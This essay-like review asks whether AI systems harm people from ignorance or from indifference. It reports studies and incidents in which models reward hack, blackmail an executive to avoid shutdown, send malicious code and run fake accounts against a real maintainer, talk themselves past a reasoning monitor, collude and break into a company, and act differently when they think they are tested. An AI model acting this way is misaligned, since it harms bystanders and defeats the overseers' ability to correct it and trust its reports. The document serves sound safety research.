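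When the forecaster and AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked Barnett for a way to use such a model, Barnett suggested that developers ask a future model whether each outcome is good or bad, and use its answers as rewards to train an agent. He gave this general strategy a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction, provided developers also solve the problem of making the agent adopt the goal they are training it towards.

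Kokotajlo asked which goal that is. The agent might learn to produce outcomes that the judging model rates as good, which would give it a reason to tamper with the judge. It might learn to produce outcomes that the judge would rate as good if nobody had tampered with it, which is the goal Barnett had in mind. Or it might learn to produce outcomes that really are good for people. Kokotajlo then imagined the agent reading a paper that contains a harmful piece of text that the judge, because of some quirk, scores very highly. An agent with the goal Barnett had in mind would start producing that text, although it could see that the text was harmful.

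An agent built around an excellent specification of human values would still be indifferent to human welfare, because its objective refers to a judge's verdict. In rare cases, that verdict doesn't match human welfare.

Rare mistakes by the judge become a bigger problem as agents become more capable. Suppose the judge is wrong about one plan in a million, and rates each such plan above every good one. An agent that considers ten plans has a one-in-100,000 chance of finding one. With the same judge, an agent that considers ten million plans will find about ten, and will choose one of them because they have the highest scores.

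The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made this objection to Barnett in the newsletter *AI #33* (2023). He thought GPT-4 was good at predicting which preferences people would consciously express with little time to think. This mostly works for now, but he expected a much more powerful optimiser to need a much more exact objective, which would bring back the problem of the literal genie for a different reason.

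One of Mowshowitz's readers objected that training on a reward doesn't necessarily produce a system that wants the reward. Human brains learn from pleasure, yet most people don't live for pleasure alone. Mowshowitz agreed that a system may end up pursuing other things that tend to bring reward, but expected the difference to shrink as systems become more capable. The reader's example makes the outcome harder to predict than Kokotajlo's list of goals suggests. An agent trained by a flawed judge might develop real concern for people, as children sometimes turn out kinder than the adults who praised and punished them, or it might develop a goal that neither the judge nor the developers wanted.

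### The easiest goal to learn

Training tends to find whatever simple rule fits the examples, so whether it produces concern for people depends partly on how simple that concern is compared with other goals that fit. A participant in the debate over Barnett's post argued that better understanding doesn't necessarily give concern for people an advantage, because a system with a good world model can more easily pick out any goal in it, including bad ones.

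Suppose that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that training will settle on it, and that "help people" takes 60 bits to describe while "get high ratings from people" takes 50. If both goals fit the training examples equally well, the second is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as likely. If a better world model cuts the figures to 30 and 20, the second is still 1,024 times as likely, because the gap is still 10 bits. The odds of "help people" improve only if the gap narrows. With figures of 12 and 10, the second goal is only four times as likely.

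Nobody knows the real figures, or even which goal is simpler. Carlsmith points out that language models are exposed to ideas like helpfulness very early in training, which is a reason to think that the difference in simplicity may be small or that the kind goal may be simpler. The participant who made the argument thought the success of language models suggests that a different goal, pure prediction, might also be quite simple.

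Developers can also affect which goal the system is likely to learn by choosing examples in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. If people catch flattering but harmful answers and mark them down, a system that aims for high ratings can be expected to flatter them only where they won't catch it. Good behaviour in training also doesn't rule out a long-term goal that the system is hiding until later.

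### How anyone would know that a model only predicts

One participant in the debate asked Yudkowsky why he thought GPT-4 predicts human preferences but doesn't have them, and what anyone knows about the inside of a language model that would justify this view. Developers can train a model to flatter its users less, for instance, and its behaviour changes. The participant asked why that isn't evidence that developers can influence what the model wants.

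Another participant replied that "GPTs are predictors" describes only the model's output, a set of probabilities for the next piece of text, and doesn't explain why a given model produces some probabilities rather than others. A chess program also only outputs moves, but people can still usefully describe it as trying to win.

If an objective is a standard for ranking outcomes, a language model could have one. A model that reliably picks the more helpful of two actions in many kinds of situations has something that works like a preference for helping. But it is uncertain which standard the model is using, since the more helpful action is usually also the one that wins approval.

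A reader who shared Yudkowsky's view wrote that current models do care about our preferences, but that the aim was always to make powerful AI care about them robustly. Such an AI would have no competing goals, would apply its concern correctly in new situations, and would still care under much stronger optimisation. This framing of the disagreement is more useful because it makes caring a matter of degree, which researchers can test.

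The writer Gwern gave a small example of a model that understands what people want but does something else. Every week for about a year, he asked ChatGPT for a poem that doesn't rhyme, and nearly every time it wrote one that did. It could correctly identify which of its words rhymed, yet it rhymed again when he complained. A much weaker OpenAI model, without the same training on human ratings, wrote an unrhymed poem about pizza on Gwern's first attempt, which counts against another reader's view that ChatGPT simply lacked the ability. Gwern suspected that the ratings had taught ChatGPT to stick to verse that people reliably approved of.

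OpenAI did not want a model that couldn't stop rhyming, and newer versions had already begun to improve when Gwern described the problem. The rhyming is still good evidence that training on approval can leave a system with a habit that conflicts with a request it understands. The improvement is evidence that developers can correct such habits when users can see them. A habit of giving people comforting advice that harms them years later would be much harder to notice than rhyming.

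### What people say and what they would want

Some of the argument over GPT-4 arises because people use "human values" in two ways. The phrase can mean what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in some situation. It can also mean what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and heard the best arguments, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition.

GPT-4 was already quite good at reporting values in the first sense, as most people are. Finding out what we would want after ideal reflection is much harder, because it may depend on arguments that nobody has made yet. In 1750, the average person in many countries considered slavery acceptable. A powerful machine that took average opinion at that time as its permanent objective would have preserved slavery, even if it could predict that people would later condemn it.

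Soares's reply to Barnett relies on something close to the second meaning. He wrote that the hard part was always finding ideas that remain good when something extremely powerful pursues them, and that sensible answers to everyday dilemmas, such as calling an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, don't determine what those ideas are. Barnett asked whether ordinary people could find such ideas either. Soares answered that they can't do it directly, but that sufficiently careful people could point a machine at whatever humanity would conclude on reflection. He thought that pointing it at a language model's prediction of that conclusion would probably turn out worse, since small errors in the model's account of how people reflect could grow into large differences in the result.

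Barnett's best answer is that human survival doesn't require an AI to have ideal values. He quotes Yudkowsky saying that alignment is difficult even if all we ask is that an AI almost certainly won't "disassemble literally everyone". Ordinary opinion is enough to judge that outcome bad, and GPT-4 would have rated it as bad too. Ordinary opinion is also enough in the case of the mother in the burning building, since rescuing her doesn't raise any unsolved problems in ethics.

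Barnett therefore seems right about machines that do limited jobs under human supervision, for which ordinary judgement is enough. Soares has the better case for a machine that would decide the whole future with nobody able to correct it. But he also wrote that choosing the right target is less than a fifth of the alignment problem. In his view, most of the difficulty is in getting a machine to pursue any chosen target at all, and GPT-4's moral judgement is not evidence about that.

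### A machine that is unsure of its objective

Russell proposes building machines whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences. Such a machine would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people say and do, instead of following a fixed specification. It would treat an attempt to switch it off as information, because people usually stop things that are going badly.

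Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked out the basic calculation in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper from 2016. A machine can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan to a person who can switch it off. Let *U* be the value of the plan to the person. The person knows *U*, but the machine doesn't. If the machine acts at once, it can expect E[*U*], the average of the values it considers possible. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it defers, the person allows the plan when *U* is above 0 and stops it otherwise, so the machine can expect E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never worse than the other options:

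E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

For example, suppose a machine running a town's services plans to move the market. By its estimate, the move is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40 to the residents. Moving the market at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. Deferring to the residents has an expected value of 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30, because they will stop the plan if it is bad for them. The machine therefore leaves its off switch alone. Russell's coffee robot, by contrast, disabled the person even when the chance of being switched off was one in a million.

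The difference is that the second machine values the residents' welfare as an end in itself and knows it can learn from them. Both are necessary. An indifferent machine could be just as uncertain about what the residents want, but it would have no reason to ask them unless the answer affected its own goal.

Real people make mistakes, which weakens the result. Suppose the residents make the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, whether the plan is good or bad, and let *p* be the machine's estimate of the chance that the plan is good. Acting at once is worth 60*p* − 40(1 − *p*), and deferring is worth 57*p* − 2(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.5, deferring is worth 27.5 and acting only 10. But once *p* is above about 0.93, the machine does better by ignoring the residents. At *p* = 0.99, acting is worth 59 and deferring only 56.4.

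So the machine stops deferring to the residents as it becomes more certain. If it has learned correctly what they want, they lose little, since it will usually do what they would have chosen if they made no mistakes. The danger is that it has learned the wrong thing and they can no longer correct it. Suppose its designers told it to treat votes as perfect evidence of what people value. After enough votes, it becomes certain that the residents want the market moved, and it treats their protests as the usual 5 per cent of mistakes, even though it is still trying to satisfy their preferences as it understands them.

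Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Barnett quotes a page about it from Arbital, a website on AI alignment. According to the page, a rule for learning human values could be much simpler than a complete description of them, but as of 2017 critics had immediately found a serious flaw in every such rule proposed.

Under this proposal, a machine built on a language model would start with a good idea of what people want, so it would propose fewer terrible plans. But it might also start out so confident that it rarely asked. Designers could keep it from becoming too certain, or make it respect the switch whatever it believes about the plan. The second option has the same difficulty as Loosemore's checking code, because designers must first get the machine to care about the switch.

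### What training has shown

Companies mostly take a model that has learned from a vast amount of text and train it further on examples of the conduct they want, rather than following Russell's design. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and other Anthropic researchers used older versions of Claude to test how far the effects of such training carry over to new situations. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas in which it could misbehave.

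Training the model on cases like those in the test improved its test score, but it did no better on separate audits of its behaviour. The researchers had much more success with training that was very different from the test. They trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own, and its misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

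This is the best evidence so far that understanding can make values easier to instil. Giving advice about somebody else's dilemma mainly exercises a model's knowledge of what people should do, yet this training changed how the model acted in situations quite unlike the ones it had trained on. If prediction and preference were strictly separate, one might expect the model to give excellent advice but still misbehave. The change in behaviour is what Barnett and Carlsmith would hope for, since the developers didn't have to define good conduct in code or foresee each temptation.

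Yudkowsky's side can point to the models trained directly on cases like the test. These models presumably knew roughly as much about right and wrong as the other models, yet their improvement didn't extend to the audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the training had worked. The result fits the worry that a system can learn to do well where people check without acquiring the more general concern those people wanted it to have.

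Anthropic's own experience is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey, writing for the team that studies what happens inside the company's models, judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character, he wrote, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a broad judgement rather than an experiment, but it comes from people who work closely with the models and have good reason to want better results.

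Lindsey's judgement is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*. Some training carries over well but much of it doesn't, even though all of it starts from models that understand people. Getting a machine to care about what people want therefore takes more than a small step beyond getting it to know what they want. The two are still related, since the training that worked best appears to have used what the model already understood.

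The experiments can't show whether the improved models acquired concern for people or a more general habit of acting as a good adviser would recommend. For most purposes this may not matter, because the habit protects people too. It would matter if a model could gain a great deal, nobody was likely to find out, and no adviser in its training had faced anything similar. A near-zero score on fictional dilemmas is weak evidence of how the model would act then, particularly if it can tell that the dilemmas are fictional.

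## Whether today's AI agents harm people from ignorance or from indifference

AI agents have now harmed, or tried to harm, people who had nothing to do with their tasks. Researchers can return such an agent to the moment before it acted, change the information it has and run it again, so they have a better chance of learning why it acted than they would with a person or a firm.

### Telling the two failures apart

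In the simplest test, researchers stop the agent just before the harmful act and ask it, as a separate question, whether the act would hurt a real person. If it says no, it may be ignorant of the harm; if it says yes, it has the knowledge but may not use it while working on the task, just as a driver racing to catch a train can know there is a school on the next street and still not think of it.

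A stronger test is to tell the agent the facts and let it continue. When the two dam-building firms received the hydrologists' report, the ignorant firm switched to the low dam and the indifferent firm built the high one anyway. Suppose an agent attacks a stranger's computer in 80 of 100 runs. If this drops to 5 when the agent is told that the stranger is real, ignorance explains nearly all the attacks. If it stays at 80, ignorance explains none of them, provided the agent believed what it was told. A drop to 40 is harder to interpret, because the agent might give the stranger too little weight or might doubt the information in some runs.

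Researchers can search an agent's chain of thought for mentions of the victim. An agent that wrote "this will ruin her, but the task comes first" would be showing indifference. If the agent never mentions the victim, it may not have thought of the harm, or it may have recognized the harm without changing its plan.

An agent may also harm people because it thinks it is in a test. If it believes the people it deals with are invented, it may attack because it sees no real person who could be hurt. Thinking it is in a test can also give it a reason to behave well, if it believes somebody is grading its conduct.

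The other is that the agent's behaviour is incoherent, so that the harm doesn't serve any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ran models many times on the same problems and divided the errors into bias, which recurs from run to run, and variance, which changes. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

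For example, suppose an agent should leave a stranger alone, and we score each run 1 if the agent attacks and 0 if it doesn't. If it attacks in a proportion *p* of runs, bias² is *p*² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to *p*, so incoherence is 1 − *p*. An agent that attacks in every run has an incoherence of 0, and one that attacks in a tenth of its runs has 0.9.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. In several settings, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. But variation between runs doesn't rule out indifference. A firm that gives no weight to a dam's effect on nearby wells may still build a lower dam in some years because the price of concrete has risen.

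### Cheating that the model admits

In June 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported a fairly clear case of models doing what they know they shouldn't. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes agents that got high scores by tampering with the scoring instead of solving the problem. For instance, when METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster, the model changed the timer to always show a fast result.

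METR caught o3 cheating in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 per cent) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. It cheated in every run of one research task, which is hard to explain as random error.

METR also asked o3 ten times whether its cheating was in line with what the user intended, and it answered no every time. Telling the model to solve the problem in the intended way made little difference. So o3 understood what the user meant but cheated anyway. Being in a test is not much of an excuse, since cheating is wrong in a test too.

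This is evidence of indifference to what the user meant, which is narrower than indifference to human welfare. The harm was that a researcher got a misleading score. A model that ignores a programmer's wishes about a timer might still refuse to injure anyone.

### Blackmail at an invented company

Another experiment from 2025 put a person's interests in conflict with the agent's plans. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the agent learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the agent down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

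Ignorance is a poor explanation for the blackmail, because blackmail works only if the victim fears exposure. The agent has to predict that exposure would harm the executive in order to expect him to give in. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then did it anyway.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive less often when researchers instructed it not to put people in danger or use their personal affairs as leverage, but it still did so in 37 per cent of runs. The drop suggests that the model gave some weight to the instructions. It doesn't show how much weight the model gave to the executive, because an agent can obey a rule against blackmail without caring about the person the rule protects.

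The researchers also compared runs in which Claude Opus 4 said the situation was real with runs in which it said it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs it called real and 6.5 per cent of those it called a test. If the model had blackmailed him because it thought nobody would get hurt, it should have done so more often when it said it was in a test. It may have behaved better in those runs because it suspected that someone was judging it, or whatever made it question the scenario may also have made it more careful.

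The researchers designed the scenario to leave the agent few acceptable ways to protect itself, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would blackmail someone. Anthropic (2026) later ran new simulations on models from six developers and pointed to a case outside the laboratory as a warning sign. An agent built with OpenClaw had offered a change to matplotlib, a software library. After a human maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Writing that attack required some idea of what would hurt him.

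### Claude Mythos 5 and the maintainer

The most informative case so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it tested how well AI agents could retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. It ran the test 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

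According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. The instructions were also faulty. They ruled out the intended route, which made the challenge very difficult or even impossible to solve within the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

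In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. It also told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". The attempt failed, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

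Mythos 5 called the people it attacked "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed this, it was ignorant of the most important fact about them, which is that they were real. In August, AISI's researchers did not yet know to what extent it had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

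The institute published its answer in October, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and inserted up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real.

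They let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns in a simulation with no internet access. They separately asked it whether attacking would harm a real person. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16, for 225 runs per model. They counted a run as an attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

With about four clarifications on average, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its rate of attack didn't fall. With all 16 clarifications, it attacked in 25 runs out of 25. An agent that attacked only 88 per cent of the time would have about a 4 per cent chance of attacking in all 25, so this is not the erratic behaviour described in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

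This is strong evidence against plain ignorance. The model had the facts and could draw the right conclusion from them when asked, but they didn't change what it did.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack, and the number of attacks fell from 25 to 3. Järviniemi and colleagues are concerned about the three remaining attacks. The 22 runs in which the model stopped also suggest that it gave much more weight to a direct order than to the person it was about to harm.

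Other models behaved like Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

The size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Perhaps asking about harm prompts a model to think about something it otherwise leaves out.

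The written reasoning fits this. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. In the others, the model knew about the possible harm but didn't think of it. Such an agent needs a reminder more than new information, but Mythos 5 attacked despite having 16 reminders in its summary.

### Reasoning towards a convenient answer

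When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued at length that he or she was not. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that someone had planted the project for the exercise, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 34 per cent, it argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the route it had found must be the intended one. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although it was released in June 2026.

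All 15 kinds of argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to carry on. If errors were equally likely to support either conclusion, 15 independent kinds would all support the same one about once in 16,000 times. They aren't really independent, but the imbalance is still hard to explain by chance. Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, without any evidence to support the change.

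Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They don't think a lack of ability explains it, because Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they had no access to the details of that training and their evidence is indirect.

Motivated reasoning doesn't fit neatly under ignorance or indifference, because the objective, which is only supposed to rank outcomes, seems to have influenced the world model's predictions. It is as if the managers of the dam-building firm read the hydrologists' report, saw that it would stop the project, and decided it must be a forgery.

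Making excuses is also odd behaviour for a completely indifferent agent. A firm that gives the wells no weight doesn't need to prove that the report is a forgery, because it would build the high dam anyway. So the excuses suggest that Mythos 5 gave some weight to not harming people, or at least to being able to describe what it did as acceptable. If so, this affected what the model said about the maintainer more than how it treated them.

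Other incidents involving Anthropic's models help to choose between these possibilities. In July 2026, the company disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests by an outside partner, which had told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic first said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based solely on what they said they believed.

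One of these incidents also involved Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed the evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time and without the task. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to complete.

In several places, Mythos 5 also responded to signs that it was on the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. We would expect this from an indifferent planner, which would mainly consider whether the step will succeed. The model admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer, which suggests that some of its excuses were meant for observers. However, it stopped when the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous,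 so its indifference wasn't complete.

The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target in the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. This is closer to ignorance than to indifference, though the model misjudged its permission rather than the harm, and a more careful agent would have checked whether the attack was authorised.

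An unreleased research model appeared to show concern by stopping its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. However, when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. A single outcome, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about an agent's objective.

Anthropic calls AISI's incident "a serious failure of alignment", according to Constantin, and the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny. To win someone over with invented people, an agent needs some understanding of how that person decides whom to trust, so Pinker and Brooks are right that such an agent has to understand people to some extent. Here the agent used that understanding to pressure the maintainer.

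Motivated reasoning also causes a practical problem for developers who monitor a model's reasoning to detect misconduct. Anthropic tested a new monitor of this kind on the earlier Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor missed it. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that no real harm was taking place.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were supposed to be solving hacking problems in isolation, but in the same month as AISI's incident they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Schneier and Raghavan write in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* that the model took its goal of a high score literally and broke in to steal the answers. They quote OpenAI's description of the model as "hyperfocused on finding a solution".

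METR investigated the break-in and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should not have been able to communicate had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

Incoherence probably doesn't explain this. A single agent may go off course at random, but hundreds would not converge on the same company by chance. The agents probably didn't misread the task either, since agents that try to find out how they will be scored already distinguish a good score from doing the task.

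We can't tell from the motive alone whether the agents thought about the people at Hugging Face. An agent looking for the scoring rules could be unaware of the trouble it causes, or aware of it and indifferent. To tell the difference, researchers would have to do what AISI did with Mythos 5 and see whether the agents still attack after learning about the harm.

### The genie coefficient

In Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan propose measuring this kind of misconduct in ordinary use with a "genie coefficient", the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. People have to judge the gap, because the standard is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean.

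Some researchers distinguish two kinds of AI agent failure, named after figures from legend. Dionysus granted King Midas's wish that everything he touched should turn to gold, so his food and his daughter turned to gold too. A Dionysus failure is an over-literal reading of a request, as when someone asks an agent to deal with spam calls and it changes their phone number. The golem of Prague went to unreasonable extremes to protect its community. A golem failure is a shortcut in which the agent does what the user intended but harms whatever is in its way. Asked for a concert ticket, for example, it might pose as millions of buyers and crowd out everyone else in the queue. A single task can involve both kinds of failure.

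Over-literal reading corresponds only roughly to ignorance, and harmful shortcuts only roughly to indifference. In METR's test, o3 got a fast time without writing a fast program, which looks like a Dionysus failure, yet it knew that this wasn't what the user meant. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was taking a shortcut, but it assumed that it was deleting test data. Schneier and Raghavan present the Hugging Face break-in as a case of literalness, but by their own definitions it looks more like a golem failure, since the main victims were outsiders.

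The coefficient measures what an agent does, which alone can't show whether it acted from ignorance or indifference. The proposed tests could show this with a small addition. They would give an agent the same request in several contexts, each with a different reasonable response. If one version of the ticket task told the agent what would happen to the other buyers, an ignorant agent should change its plan and an indifferent one should not.

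They also want to weight each failure by the harm it would cause. Suppose one agent fails 10 of 100 tasks and does $10 of damage each time, while another fails only one but does $10,000 of damage. Counting failures makes the first agent look ten times worse, even though the second does a hundred times as much damage. They would also mark down agents that avoid mistakes by refusing to act or asking too many questions.

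To find such failures, testers have to offer real temptations, including some tasks that an agent can't complete honestly. Schneier and Raghavan would do this in an isolated copy of a real system. One of their readers objected that the isolation is the weak point, and the Hugging Face break-in supports this, because OpenAI's agents escaped from such an environment. Another reader pointed out that AI systems can tell when they are being tested, or soon will. AISI's work suggests that this is already a serious problem.

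### How far the models differ

If a capable agent had to care about people, or had to be indifferent to them, the leading models should behave alike, or at least change in the same direction as they improve. They do neither. AISI wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises in which an agent could attack an uninvolved outsider, and Järviniemi and colleagues report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to one:

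| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The three OpenAI models got worse as they became more capable, from 0 to 7 to 32 per cent. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which describes the institute's tests before Astra's public release, also found that Astra attacked more often than the two earlier models. Anthropic's models got much worse between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, but the rate for Mythos 5.1, the direct successor of Mythos 5, is 200 times lower.

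Some of the low attack rates are not evidence of concern for people. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but the main reason it gave in its reasoning was practical obstacles. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mostly gave the same reason when they held back. These models may attack more once they can overcome the obstacles. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, as did both of the other OpenAI models when they held back. That is better evidence of restraint, although a model can also stay in scope because it is obeying rules.

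The improvement in Anthropic's newer models is hard to interpret, because these models are also better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better objectives.

cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to something it chose to do, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

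In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. An agent that attacks someone it correctly believes to be fictional isn't ignorant of any harm, and its attack doesn't show that it would disregard a real person. GPT-6 Astra still broke the rules of the exercise, and Mythos 5 has made the same claim about fabricated results when the person was real.

Cheating rates vary just as widely. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing results from its own tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, nearly 80 times the lowest rate.

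All of these models can explain what cheating is, so differences in understanding can't explain why some cheat more than others. This is evidence against the idea that a machine will do what people want if it understands what they want. The tracker is equally strong evidence against the idea that greater capability makes a model indifferent, because the three models that cheated least are among the most capable in the world.

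Developers train their models differently and keep adjusting the training when something goes wrong, which is a more likely explanation for both Gray Swan's and AISI's results than differences in capability. The weaker models cheat most in Gray Swan's results, so someone who agrees with Pinker might argue that capability and good conduct go together. But in AISI's exercises, one of the strongest models attacked most often, and its next version attacked far less often while being just as capable. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to its reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test that the model hadn't trained on. *Teaching Claude Why* similarly reports that some training changed how models behaved in quite different situations.

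A low cheating rate is good for users whatever the reason, but Gray Swan would give the same score to an agent that cares about people, one that follows rules, and one that expects someone to check.
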